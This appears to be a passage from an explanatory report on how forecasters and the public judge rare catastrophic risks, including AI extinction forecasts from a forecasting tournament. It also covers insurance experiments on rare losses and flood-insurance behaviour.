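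Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this stubbornness would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of being embarrassed by events. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. This is suggestive, but someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after decades of progress would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

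The format may also have hindered agreement. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement complained about slow exchanges in written threads, and one remembered often waiting more than a week for feedback. The institute tested this explanation in a follow-up project on AI, with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The worried group put the existential risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, came to understand each other's arguments well, but they still barely converged.

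The researchers also asked how each side would change its forecast in response to various developments by 2030. Based on those responses, learning the answer to even the most useful question would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of outcomes that included AI causing human extinction or killing half of humanity. This set was broader than the one used for 2100, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the sceptics still see a substantial danger over the longer period, and much of their disagreement with the worried group seems to be about when it will arrive.

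### The first check against events

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

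Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A person who dismisses every rare event would do well on such questions until one of the events occurred.

The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. This result alone is weak evidence about anyone's calibration, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, and a good forecaster who answers many questions will sometimes see one.

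Both groups also underestimated AI progress on three other tests. The superforecasters gave the results that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while the experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four occurring, and the experts' about one in 500. But anyone who underestimated the general speed of AI progress would have been wrong about all four, so both groups probably made one mistake, and the superforecasters made it more severely. Forecasts about several catastrophes could fail in the same way if they share an assumption, for example that governments will keep control in a crisis.

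The same people expected too much change in climate technology, so none of this shows that small probabilities are generally too low. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the true amount, and the experts' was 60 times. Someone who underestimates the speed of AI progress has also not necessarily underestimated the chance of AI killing everyone, which depends in part on how people use and control AI. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results give little reason to favor either the 1% or the 6% estimate.

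### How scoring treats tiny probabilities

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 0.0001%, which was the superforecasters' median for AI causing extinction by 2030. If the event doesn't happen, the first person scores 0.001², or one in a million, and the second scores 0.000001², or one in a trillion.

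If a catastrophe does not happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million differ by only about a millionth. Forecasting 61% rather than 60% for something that does happen improves the score by almost 8,000 times as much. A forecaster trying to win a contest scored this way therefore has little reason to spend time working out whether a remote risk is one in a thousand or one in a million.

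The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with the sign reversed so that lower is again better.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
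| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Even when the event happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes between forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001%, because both get almost the maximum penalty. Under the logarithmic score, the lower forecast gets twice the penalty of the higher one. A forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty, which matters in practice because ten of the 161 participants who estimated the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 answered exactly zero. But both scores favour the lowest forecast until the event happens, and if the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the scores.

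Researchers could instead pool many questions about different rare events and count how many of the events occur. Suppose they want to know whether the events a forecaster calls "very unlikely" have a 1% chance or a 0.1% chance. If the true figure is 1%, the chance that none of 300 independent events happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 questions without an event would be fairly good evidence against 1%. But even if the true figure is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 300 events will happen and make the result less clear.

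A more reliable test of whether the events each have a 0.1% or a 1% chance needs about 630 questions. The researchers could choose 0.1% if no more than two of the events happen and 1% otherwise, and they would be wrong less than 5% of the time whichever figure is true. Ruling out 0.1% in favour of one in a million would take about 3,000 questions with no event. The tournament's 38 settled questions are far too few, even if all of them had concerned rare events. The chance of seeing no event in 38 questions is 68% if each event has a 1% chance and 96% if each has a 0.1% chance.

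The Brier score would be of little help even with 630 questions. If no event happened in any of them, a forecaster who always said 0.1% would beat one who always said 1% by a total of 0.06. The second forecaster could close that gap by saying 70% rather than 60% on one ordinary question about an event that happened. The calculations also assume that the events are independent, and the AI results show that this is a strong assumption.

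Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers, was meant to help, and its results favour the lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' answers, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the corresponding experts it was 0.24%, far below the 3% for all AI experts, but that group had only five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, perhaps because they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts.

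### The 2008 Oxford survey and objections to expert estimates

One of the few earlier sources to compare these figures with is an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran at a conference in Oxford in 2008. Respondents put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% from AI, 2.05% from pathogens and 1% from nuclear war. The tournament's specialists gave figures about half as high for each.

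Karger is somewhat reassured that the tournament's experts broadly agree with earlier expert surveys. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the surveys had sampled different kinds of people. A conference on global catastrophe attracts people who worry about it, and the tournament recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives such risks unusual priority. Of the 14 biological specialists who started, eight were graduate students and one was a professor. Williams says the group is unlikely to represent its field.

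Selection could also have worked in the other direction. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecaster sample may have lost some of its strongest sceptics. If so, a more representative sample would have given even lower numbers, and the true answer need not lie between the two groups' medians.

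The medians also hide wide differences within each group. One superforecaster initially gave a 21.9% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030, while the group's final median was one in a million. When answers vary this much, the method of averaging can matter more than who took part. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 4.2%, nearly all of it from the highest answer. The institute reports medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect. But a planner who thinks each of the five answers is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the median would leave out most of the risk.

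Participants who gave a high figure for one cause also tended to give high figures for the others. Critics suspect the numbers partly reflect temperament. Karger replies that they may reflect a considered view of how fragile the world is, or a belief that advances in AI will make other dangers worse. He concedes that the data can't distinguish these explanations from optimism and pessimism.

Perhaps the most serious doubt concerns the format of the questions, which changed the public's median answer by a factor of 750,000. A member of the institute's staff, replying to a reader in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a 750-fold effect, a thousandth of the public's, would reduce the experts' 6% to 0.008%.

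People who need a single forecast still have to decide what to do with two that conflict. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), treats the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, but warns that its forecasts may be wrong. His estimate of whether faster science does more good than harm depends heavily on which group's forecasts he uses. Karger advises running any such calculation with both sets. The disagreement matters for a decision only if the two sets lead to different conclusions, in which case nobody should be very confident in either one.

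## Experiments on how people choose when a loss is rare

In surveys and tournaments, people state a probability but rarely have to act on it. In insurance experiments, participants act on odds set by the experimenter, deciding how much to pay to avoid a loss, often with real money. According to the leading theory of risky choice, people give small probabilities too much weight, so they should be keen to insure against rare losses. Many participants do pay far more than the cover is worth, but many others refuse to pay anything.

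### How much weight a small probability gets

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this theory, called prospect theory, in 1979. It says that people multiply the value they attach to an outcome by a "decision weight" rather than by its probability. Researchers infer the weights from people's choices, not from the probabilities they state. As Hertwig, Barron and colleagues explain in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), the weights are higher than the probabilities when the probabilities are small, and lower when they are large. This could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

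With the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for prospect theory in 1992, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%. The homeowner from earlier faces a 1% yearly chance of losing a $200,000 house. Her expected loss is $2,000 a year, but with a weight of 4% she would pay up to $8,000 for full cover. The full theory lowers that maximum to about $5,000, because it also assumes that the second $100,000 of a loss hurts less than the first. Both figures are well above $1,500, so a homeowner who declines full cover at that price doesn't fit the theory.

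The mismatch gets worse as losses get rarer. The same formula gives a one in 10,000 chance a weight about 17 times its size. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami point out in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions* (2009) that such functions imply people will insure fully against any loss that is rare enough, even if the premium is unfair and buying the policy has a fixed cost. But they note that in practice people ignore events of extremely low probability.

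### Paying to avoid a rare loss

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to imagine drawing balls from baskets, where some balls brought a loss unless the player had bought insurance. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.

One explanation is that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Losing $1,000 then feels less than ten times as bad as losing $100, so a 1% chance of losing $1,000 seems better than a 10% chance of losing $100, although the expected loss is $10 in both cases. The other explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below their "threshold of concern". If insurance is very cheap, people will still pay something for it under the first explanation, but under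 the second they will pay nothing if the probability of the loss is below their threshold.

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had participants bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, the bids split into two groups, one at zero and the other much higher than the expected loss of 4 cents.

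With 4 cents at stake, some people may have bid zero only because the sum was too small to bother with. But when McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40, they saw a similar split, and it lasted through 50 rounds. The split also makes averages misleading. If half of a group bids nothing and the other half bids twice the expected loss, the average bid equals the expected loss, even though nobody bid that amount.

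Economists later revisited the basket game and reached the opposite conclusion about rare losses. When participants had nothing at stake, they again bought more insurance when losses were more likely. In the main experiment, nearly all participants earned $60 in a quiz and could then lose some or all of it. They made 18 insurance decisions, one of which counted. When the experimenters held constant the expected loss and the premium's mark-up over it, participants bought more insurance against the less likely losses, as prospect theory predicts. This result means that rarity alone can't explain why people in flood zones go without insurance.

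Slovic's imaginary games may therefore be weak evidence about real choices, but some people also pay nothing for protection when the stakes are real. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), Schade and colleagues used large sums and very small probabilities. They gave some participants exact odds and others vague odds. In both versions, many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

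When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay and the others offered more. Uncertainty about the numbers therefore made the risk harder to dismiss in this experiment, though people sometimes suggest it does the opposite for global catastrophes, whose odds are always vague. Participants' worry also affected their offers much more than the probability they had in mind. Making a vague probability 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay.

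### The threshold of concern

The zeros in these experiments suggest a threshold but don't show where it lies. Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, tried to locate it by asking 1,041 Dutch homeowners about nine flood probabilities, from one in 10,000 a year to 95%. The homeowners imagined that a flood would do €60,000 of damage to their house and that the government would not compensate them. At each probability, they could name the most they would pay for full cover or choose to stay uninsured.

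Most people had a very low threshold, or none. Robinson and Botzen set aside 59 people who refused insurance even when the chance of a flood was 95%. Of the rest, 79.7% would pay something when the chance was one in 10,000, another 13.3% began paying at one in 1,000, and 3.8% at one in 100. Even if the 59 are counted as having a threshold, only about a quarter of all the homeowners would pay nothing at one in 10,000.

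People who worried more about floods, or expected to regret being uninsured if one came, tended to have lower thresholds, but worry and regret together accounted for only about 2% of the variation between people. Moving from the bottom to the top of the five-point worry scale lowered the threshold by about 0.4 of a step, where a typical step is the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Education and income made no detectable difference. The answers were also quite noisy. Almost half of the participants at least once offered more to insure against a less likely flood than against a more likely one.

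The experiment probably makes people look more attentive to rare floods than they are. Reading a question about a one in 10,000 flood makes them think about floods, which nothing in ordinary life may prompt them to do. Offering a few euros in a survey is also easier than finding an insurer, reading the policy and renewing it every year.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, argue that the effort of researching a risk and the available insurance can explain why otherwise rational people don't insure. Suppose it would take someone $100 worth of time to choose a policy against a $200,000 loss. If the chance of the loss is one in 100,000 a year, the expected loss is $2, so the search isn't worthwhile. At one in 100, the expected loss is $2,000, and the search is worthwhile. But people have to guess the probability before they know whether to investigate it, and if their guess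 is much too low, they will never do the research that would correct it.

### Learning the odds from experience

In most insurance experiments, participants read the odds. In ordinary life, people more often learn about a danger by living with it, and this seems to have the opposite effect on their choices.

Hertwig and colleagues compared the two ways of learning with 100 students in Israel. Half read descriptions of pairs of gambles and chose one gamble from each pair. The others saw two unlabelled buttons for each pair. Each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button, and they could click as often as they liked for free before choosing which gamble to play for money. The table shows how many took the first option in each pair. The outcomes are in points worth 2 cents each.

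| First option | Alternative | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
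| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |

The choice between a 10% chance of losing 32 and a sure loss of 3 has the same structure as an insurance decision, with the sure loss as the premium. Most people who read the odds chose the sure loss, while most of those who sampled chose the gamble. The gamble's expected loss was 3.2, slightly more than the premium, so that row alone is not evidence that readers overweight rare events. It does show how much the way people learn the odds matters. In all six pairs, the choices differed in the direction expected if rare outcomes counted for less after sampling. Only 25 students answered each version, and the difference in the last row could be due to chance.

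Part of the reason is that people stopped sampling early. The typical participant made about 15 draws, or roughly seven from each gamble. Of the 25 people who sampled the 10% chance of winning 32, 18 never saw the 32. As far as those 18 could tell, one button always paid nothing and the other always paid 3. Across the experiment, 78% of participants saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied.

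The same thing happens to people who live with a yearly risk of disaster. With a 1% risk, the chance of never experiencing the disaster in 50 years is (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰, or about 61%. With a 0.1% risk it is 95%, and with a 0.01% risk it is 99.5%. Even over a long adult life, most people therefore experience nothing to suggest that the event happens.

Someone who estimated a 1% annual risk purely from her own 50 years of experience could never get it right. If she had seen no disasters, she would estimate 0%, and if she had seen one, she would estimate 2%, twice the true figure. The average estimate across many such people would be correct, but 61% of them would think the risk was zero and the rest would think it was at least double what it is. McClelland's participants split in a similar way even though they knew the odds, so experience can't fully explain the split.

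### Whether small samples explain the whole gap

Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. On average, the share of people choosing an option differed by 9.7 percentage points between the two ways of learning. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, as insurance is, and much smaller when both were risky. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes in about a third of cases.

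Missing information does not seem to be the only cause of the gap. Wulff and colleagues picked out the cases in which people happened to see frequencies within a tenth of the true probabilities, and the gap remained in five of the six problems for which they had enough data. Some of the remaining gap may come from people giving more weight to what they saw last, but the evidence is mixed. Of 21 studies that looked for this effect, ten found it, nine found no effect and two found that early draws counted for more.

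In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) used decks of virtual cards to test the gap's possible causes separately. In one version, participants turned over every card in the deck once, so they saw the true proportions. Other versions varied how much participants knew about the deck or whether they had a record of the cards they had seen. Unrepresentative samples were the only cause that produced a clear gap by itself, though there were signs of a smaller gap when other causes were combined.

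More surprisingly, they found that people who saw representative samples still gave rare outcomes more weight than their probabilities warranted. Both teams could be right, because people may give a rare event less weight after sampling than after reading about it, yet still give it too much. The 9.7-point gap is a difference between two groups, so it can't show by itself that either group underweights rare events.

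The evidence now suggests that people who learn from experience dismiss rare losses mainly because their samples are too small to include any, rather than because they disregard losses they have seen, though something else adds a little to the effect. Telling them the odds should therefore help correct the error, but *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews evidence that people who have both a warning and their own experience often go by their experience. A warning has more influence if people hear it before they get used to taking the risk safely, and most people warned about a danger they have lived with for decades are already used to it.

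### When fear produces the opposite error

People can also worry far too much about rare dangers. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, describe an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For a $20 fine, the medians were $1 and $18. The odds had much less effect on what people would pay to avoid the shock than on what they would pay to avoid the fine.

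Sunstein and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern when they asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only the word "cancer", while others read a gruesome description of the disease.

| Risk removed | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
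| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

A tenfold difference in risk led to about a fourfold difference in payment when the description was plain, but hardly changed payment when it was gruesome. Most of the groups had fewer than 20 students, so the exact amounts mean little, but the pattern matches the shock experiment.

Anger can work in the same way as fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser cite research comparing radiation from nuclear waste, which people can blame on somebody, with radiation from natural radon in their basements. People felt far more threatened by the waste even when the risk was identical. This outrage had almost as large an effect as making the risk 4,000 times higher.

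Difficulty in telling small probabilities apart can lead people both to dismiss risks and to overreact to them. Sunstein reports an experiment in which people offered about the same amount for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. Suppose the loss is $1 million and a person will pay $1 in every case. The expected losses are $10, $1 and 10 cents, so the person pays a tenth of what the largest risk would justify and ten times what the smallest would.

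Whether people dismiss a danger or overreact to it seems to depend mostly on how it comes to their attention. They are more likely to dismiss a hazard when they have lived with it for years without harm, have no clear picture of what it would be like, and would have to go to some trouble to protect themselves. They are more likely to overreact when somebody describes the worst case vividly, when there is someone to blame, or when a disaster has just happened. Sunstein notes that even a mostly reassuring discussion can increase concern, because it brings the danger to mind.

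The concern that follows a bad experience can also fade. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers started, stopped and turned less sharply for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving increased again, though not to its old level. Each uneventful trip since the collision had given them more evidence that driving was safe.

### Stating the risk over a longer period

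If people dismiss a risk because its probability looks tiny, stating the same risk over a longer period may help. According to Sunstein, 90% of people who heard that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, that chance comes to about 1%. Robinson and Botzen cite research in which more people intended to wear seat belts after hearing the lifetime figure.

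A newer set of six online experiments tested whether people are more likely to buy insurance when a risk is stated over many rounds instead of one, and whether the effect lasts. Participants received $95 and, in each of up to 15 rounds, either paid 45 cents or took a 1% chance of losing $45. About one in 100 played for real money. Half learned that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and half learned that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. The second description raised the share who paid in the first round by 11.7 percentage points. When the experimenters presented the choice as flood insurance, the increase was 15.2 points.

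The effect lasted in most of the experiments, as the experimenters had predicted. Earlier research had suggested that it might wear off as participants went round after round without a loss, since people tend to trust their own experience over a description. The effect was smaller, at 5.7 points, among people from flood-prone parts of the United States, who bought more insurance to begin with. In that group it also disappeared in the round right after a flood, but it seemed to return later.

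Longer periods were not more persuasive than shorter ones. Compared with a 1% chance in one year, a 5% chance over five years raised purchases by 14.1 points, and an 87% chance over 200 years raised them by 16.8. Another experiment, which attached the same cumulative chance to different periods, showed that people notice the period but don't adjust for it nearly enough. A 63% chance of a flood over ten years means about 9% a year, while 63% over 200 years means about 0.5%. The yearly risk is 19 times higher over the ten-year period, but raising the stated chance from 1% to 63% had only about twice as much effect on purchases for ten years as for 200.

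Giving the risk over 30 years is useful, but it could increase sales of overpriced insurance as much as sales of fairly priced insurance. In most of the experiments, the premium equalled the expected loss, so neither buying nor refusing was a mistake for someone who cared only about the average outcome. When the experimenters nearly tripled the price, fewer people bought insurance, but the longer period still increased sales by about as much. It is probably safest to give both the yearly and the long-run figure. In the one experiment that tried this, the share of people who bought insurance was between the shares for those shown only one of the figures, although the differences were small.

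### From small losses to global catastrophes

The participants in these experiments risked losing at most some money. The word "rare" also has a different meaning in this research, where Hertwig and colleagues apply it to any outcome with a probability of 20% or less. We can therefore apply these findings to nuclear war or human extinction only by analogy.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. He quotes a 1962 study that describes people on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". They treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping the regular small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the rare flood that gets through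 does more damage than all the small ones would have done. Yudkowsky suggests that people may similarly underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody has experienced one.

He also argues that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Extinction could also have any of several causes, so someone who judges each one unlikely may underestimate the total chance.

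Both arguments are reasonable, but the same research also gives reason to expect people to overestimate the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people greatly overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. A follow-up found that the errors closely matched how much newspapers reported each cause. Many people have seen an extinction in a film, even though no one remembers a real one. Yudkowsky also describes how adding detail can make a story seem more likely when it should seem less likely. Business students due to travel to Thailand offered an average of $13.90 for terrorism insurance on the round-trip flight, but only $7.44 for cover on the whole trip, which included the flights. A vivid account of one route to extinction could easily make people think it too likely.

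A list of biases that push estimates in opposite directions can explain any answer after the fact, unless there is evidence about which bias is stronger. The surveys don't help much, because the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5% in one format and one in 15 million in another. Yudkowsky's chapter is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence that people underestimate the danger.

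The description–experience research makes more specific predictions, which differ by catastrophe. Most people know about asteroid impacts only from descriptions, which tend to make people give rare events too much weight. People have lived through decades of nuclear threats and crises that came to nothing, which should make them less concerned about nuclear war. Hertwig and Wulff mention that many South Koreans shrug off North Korean missile tests after more than 30 years of them. South Korea responded quickly to Covid-19, probably because it had handled an outbreak of another coronavirus badly in 2015. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the gap does not predict how people will react to a danger with neither a track record nor reliable odds, such as a new kind of engineered pathogen.

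People also learn less from experience about global catastrophes than about house fires. In a town of 1,000 houses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a fire, about ten have a fire each year, so a resident whose own house has never burned can learn from her neighbours. A global catastrophe happens to everyone at once, so eight billion people have the same uneventful record, and asking more of them adds no information.

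The size of the loss may also change how people think. Yudkowsky argues that human extinction seems to "trigger a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child wonder whether humanity deserves to survive. If he is right, choices about $40 may be a poor guide to how people think about extinction. But people probably still have trouble telling small probabilities apart when the loss is that large, because they have had this trouble with money, floods, electric shocks and cancer, and the surveys about extinction show signs of it too. People may plausibly also still split into those who ignore the risk and those who worry a great deal, since answers were unusually spread out in the survey that ranked extinction among eight social issues.

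The insurance experiments are least informative about what people will do to prevent a shared catastrophe such as nuclear war. Participants could pay to remove a risk completely, and only they benefited. No one can buy personal cover against a nuclear war, and one household's contribution to preventing it would make almost no difference. Someone who refuses to contribute may be dismissing the risk, or may take it seriously but see no point in paying unless millions of others do.

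## What households, voters and governments do about rare disasters

In the insurance experiments, the experimenter told participants the odds and prices. Homeowners must find out the odds themselves, and governments must justify spending on disasters that may not happen before the next election. Both do more after a disaster than before one. Flood insurance records are fairly good evidence that some people dismiss the risk entirely or almost entirely. Election results are weaker evidence, because voters and politicians might behave the same way even if they knew the exact odds.

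### Flood insurance below cost

Ordinary American home insurance doesn't cover floods, so homeowners who want flood coverage buy a separate policy, nearly always from the federal National Flood Insurance Program. Wagner (2021), in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, linked more than 70 million of these policies to records of houses and claims in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states. In high-risk zones, where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 1%, the average premium was about two-thirds of the expected payout. Over 40% of homeowners there still had no policy.

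Congress raised flood insurance premiums for some older houses in 2012 and 2014, and Wagner used these increases to estimate how demand depends on price. Only about half of the homeowners in high-risk zones would pay as much for insurance as they could expect to receive in claims. In the standard theory, anyone who dislikes risk would pay more than that.

Like the homeowner who declined cheap insurance, the people who refused may still have thought a flood was possible. Wagner also considers several reasons people might decline without misjudging the odds, and finds that none explains much of the gap.

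| Possible reason for not insuring | Evidence that it plays a limited part |
|---|---|
| Buying a policy is a nuisance | Many owners buy one when they move in and soon let it lapse, though renewal takes only a payment |
| Owners can't afford it | Premiums are about 1% of median household income, and more people buy after a flood |
| Owners could abandon a ruined house and its mortgage | About 45% own their home outright, and hurricanes raise the chance of foreclosure by only 1.6 percentage points |
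| Owners protect the house instead | This would explain at most a quarter of the gap between what uninsured owners will pay and their expected payout |
| Owners expect federal aid | The average grant would have to be $54,000, over $20,000 more than the programme allows |

That leaves misjudged risk as a plausible major cause. In surveys Wagner cites, about 40% of residents in high-risk zones were "not at all worried" about flooding in the next decade, and 60–70% of coastal homeowners underestimated their risk. A home with a 1% chance of flooding each year has an almost 10% chance of flooding at least once in a decade.

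But the bargain depends heavily on Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Without it, the average premium and the average payout were about equal. If people ignored Katrina, that would explain about 45% of the gap between what they will pay and what cover costs. Flood losses are fat-tailed, meaning that the rare largest events account for much of the total harm, so a homeowner who judged insurance by an ordinary run of years would not have seen a bargain. Economists have a similar problem, because 17 years of data with one Katrina may overstate or understate the long-run cost.

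### What people buy after a flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed insurance purchases in American communities before and after 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007. The number of policies per person was flat before a flood, rose by 8% in the year it happened, and peaked the year after at 9% above its earlier level. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer detect a difference. Even at the peak, a town that started with 200 policies would have had only about 218, so most people without insurance still didn't buy it.

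The rise is surprising because the programme doesn't change its prices after a flood, and most communities have decades of flood records. Suppose a homeowner knows that her town flooded in five of the past 50 years and puts the yearly chance at 10%. If it floods the next year, her estimate rises to six in 51, or about 12%. A neighbour who knows only about the past ten years, which had one flood, would also start at 10% but rise to two in 11, or about 18%. The neighbour's estimate would also fall faster in the years without floods that followed.

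When Gallagher tested fuller versions of these two models, the one that used the whole record predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. The models that fitted best gave older floods less weight, perhaps because people forget floods or because newcomers never heard of them. About 5.5% of the people in a typical county had arrived within the past year. A model in which residents know only about floods since they arrived could also fit the data, so the decline could happen even if nobody forgot.

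One explanation for the rise in flood insurance after a hurricane is that the government requires some people to buy it. Homeowners in high-risk areas who receive federal disaster aid must insure. Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance After the Hurricane* reports that the share of people with flood insurance rises by a little over 7% after a hurricane, but by only 1.5% excluding policies that aid recipients had to buy. The overall increase disappears within three years. A later study, limited to places where insurance is voluntary, found a 7% rise that disappeared after five years, so researchers still disagree about how much of the increase is voluntary.

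Gallagher's best evidence on this point comes from communities that didn't flood but shared a local television market with an area that did. Their flood insurance purchases rose by about a third as much as those in flooded communities, however far away they were. Their premiums hadn't changed, and they had received no aid from that flood that would have required them to buy insurance. Stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many flood stories as other stations.

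The news seems to have reminded these homeowners of flooding more than it informed them about their own risk, since they responded just as strongly when the flooded area had a different flood history from theirs. Tight budgets and the aid rules can't easily explain this. Some homeowners who had gone without insurance could apparently afford it and had no firm objection to it, but weren't thinking about floods.

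Attention can change behaviour even when people's estimates of the odds change little. Cai and Song (2016), in *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take up Decisions*, randomly assigned farmers to a game that simulated disasters. Playing the game raised the share who bought insurance by 9.1 percentage points, from a baseline of 20%. A 45% increase in the perceived probability of disaster would have had about the same effect, but the farmers' perceptions changed by much less.

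### Expecting the government to pay

Government disaster aid acts as free insurance, so people who expect it have less reason to buy a policy. *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021) studied 548 households near the Gulf Coast. Those who thought they would be eligible for home repair grants were 25% to 42% less likely to have flood insurance.

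The result depends quite a bit on the method. An earlier analysis of the same survey found that people who expected aid were more likely to insure. Landry and colleagues found the opposite when they left out households that might already have received aid, and used local politics and past aid payments to isolate the effect of expectations. Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, found that cover fell by about 3% after federal grants. The number of policies did not fall when they excluded policies that the aid rules required.

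People who rely on aid may judge the chance of a flood correctly but overestimate the aid they would receive. Wagner notes that the average grant after Hurricane Harvey in 2017 was $4,400, while the average flood insurance payout was $117,000. Researchers who asked people only about the chance of flooding would miss this error.

### Near misses

Most people have experienced more near misses than disasters. Robin Dillon, who studies decisions about risk, defines a near miss as an event in which someone has a real chance of suffering a disaster but escapes by luck. In experiments about hurricanes, people who learned of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. The effect also appeared in evacuation decisions, and it remained strong when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

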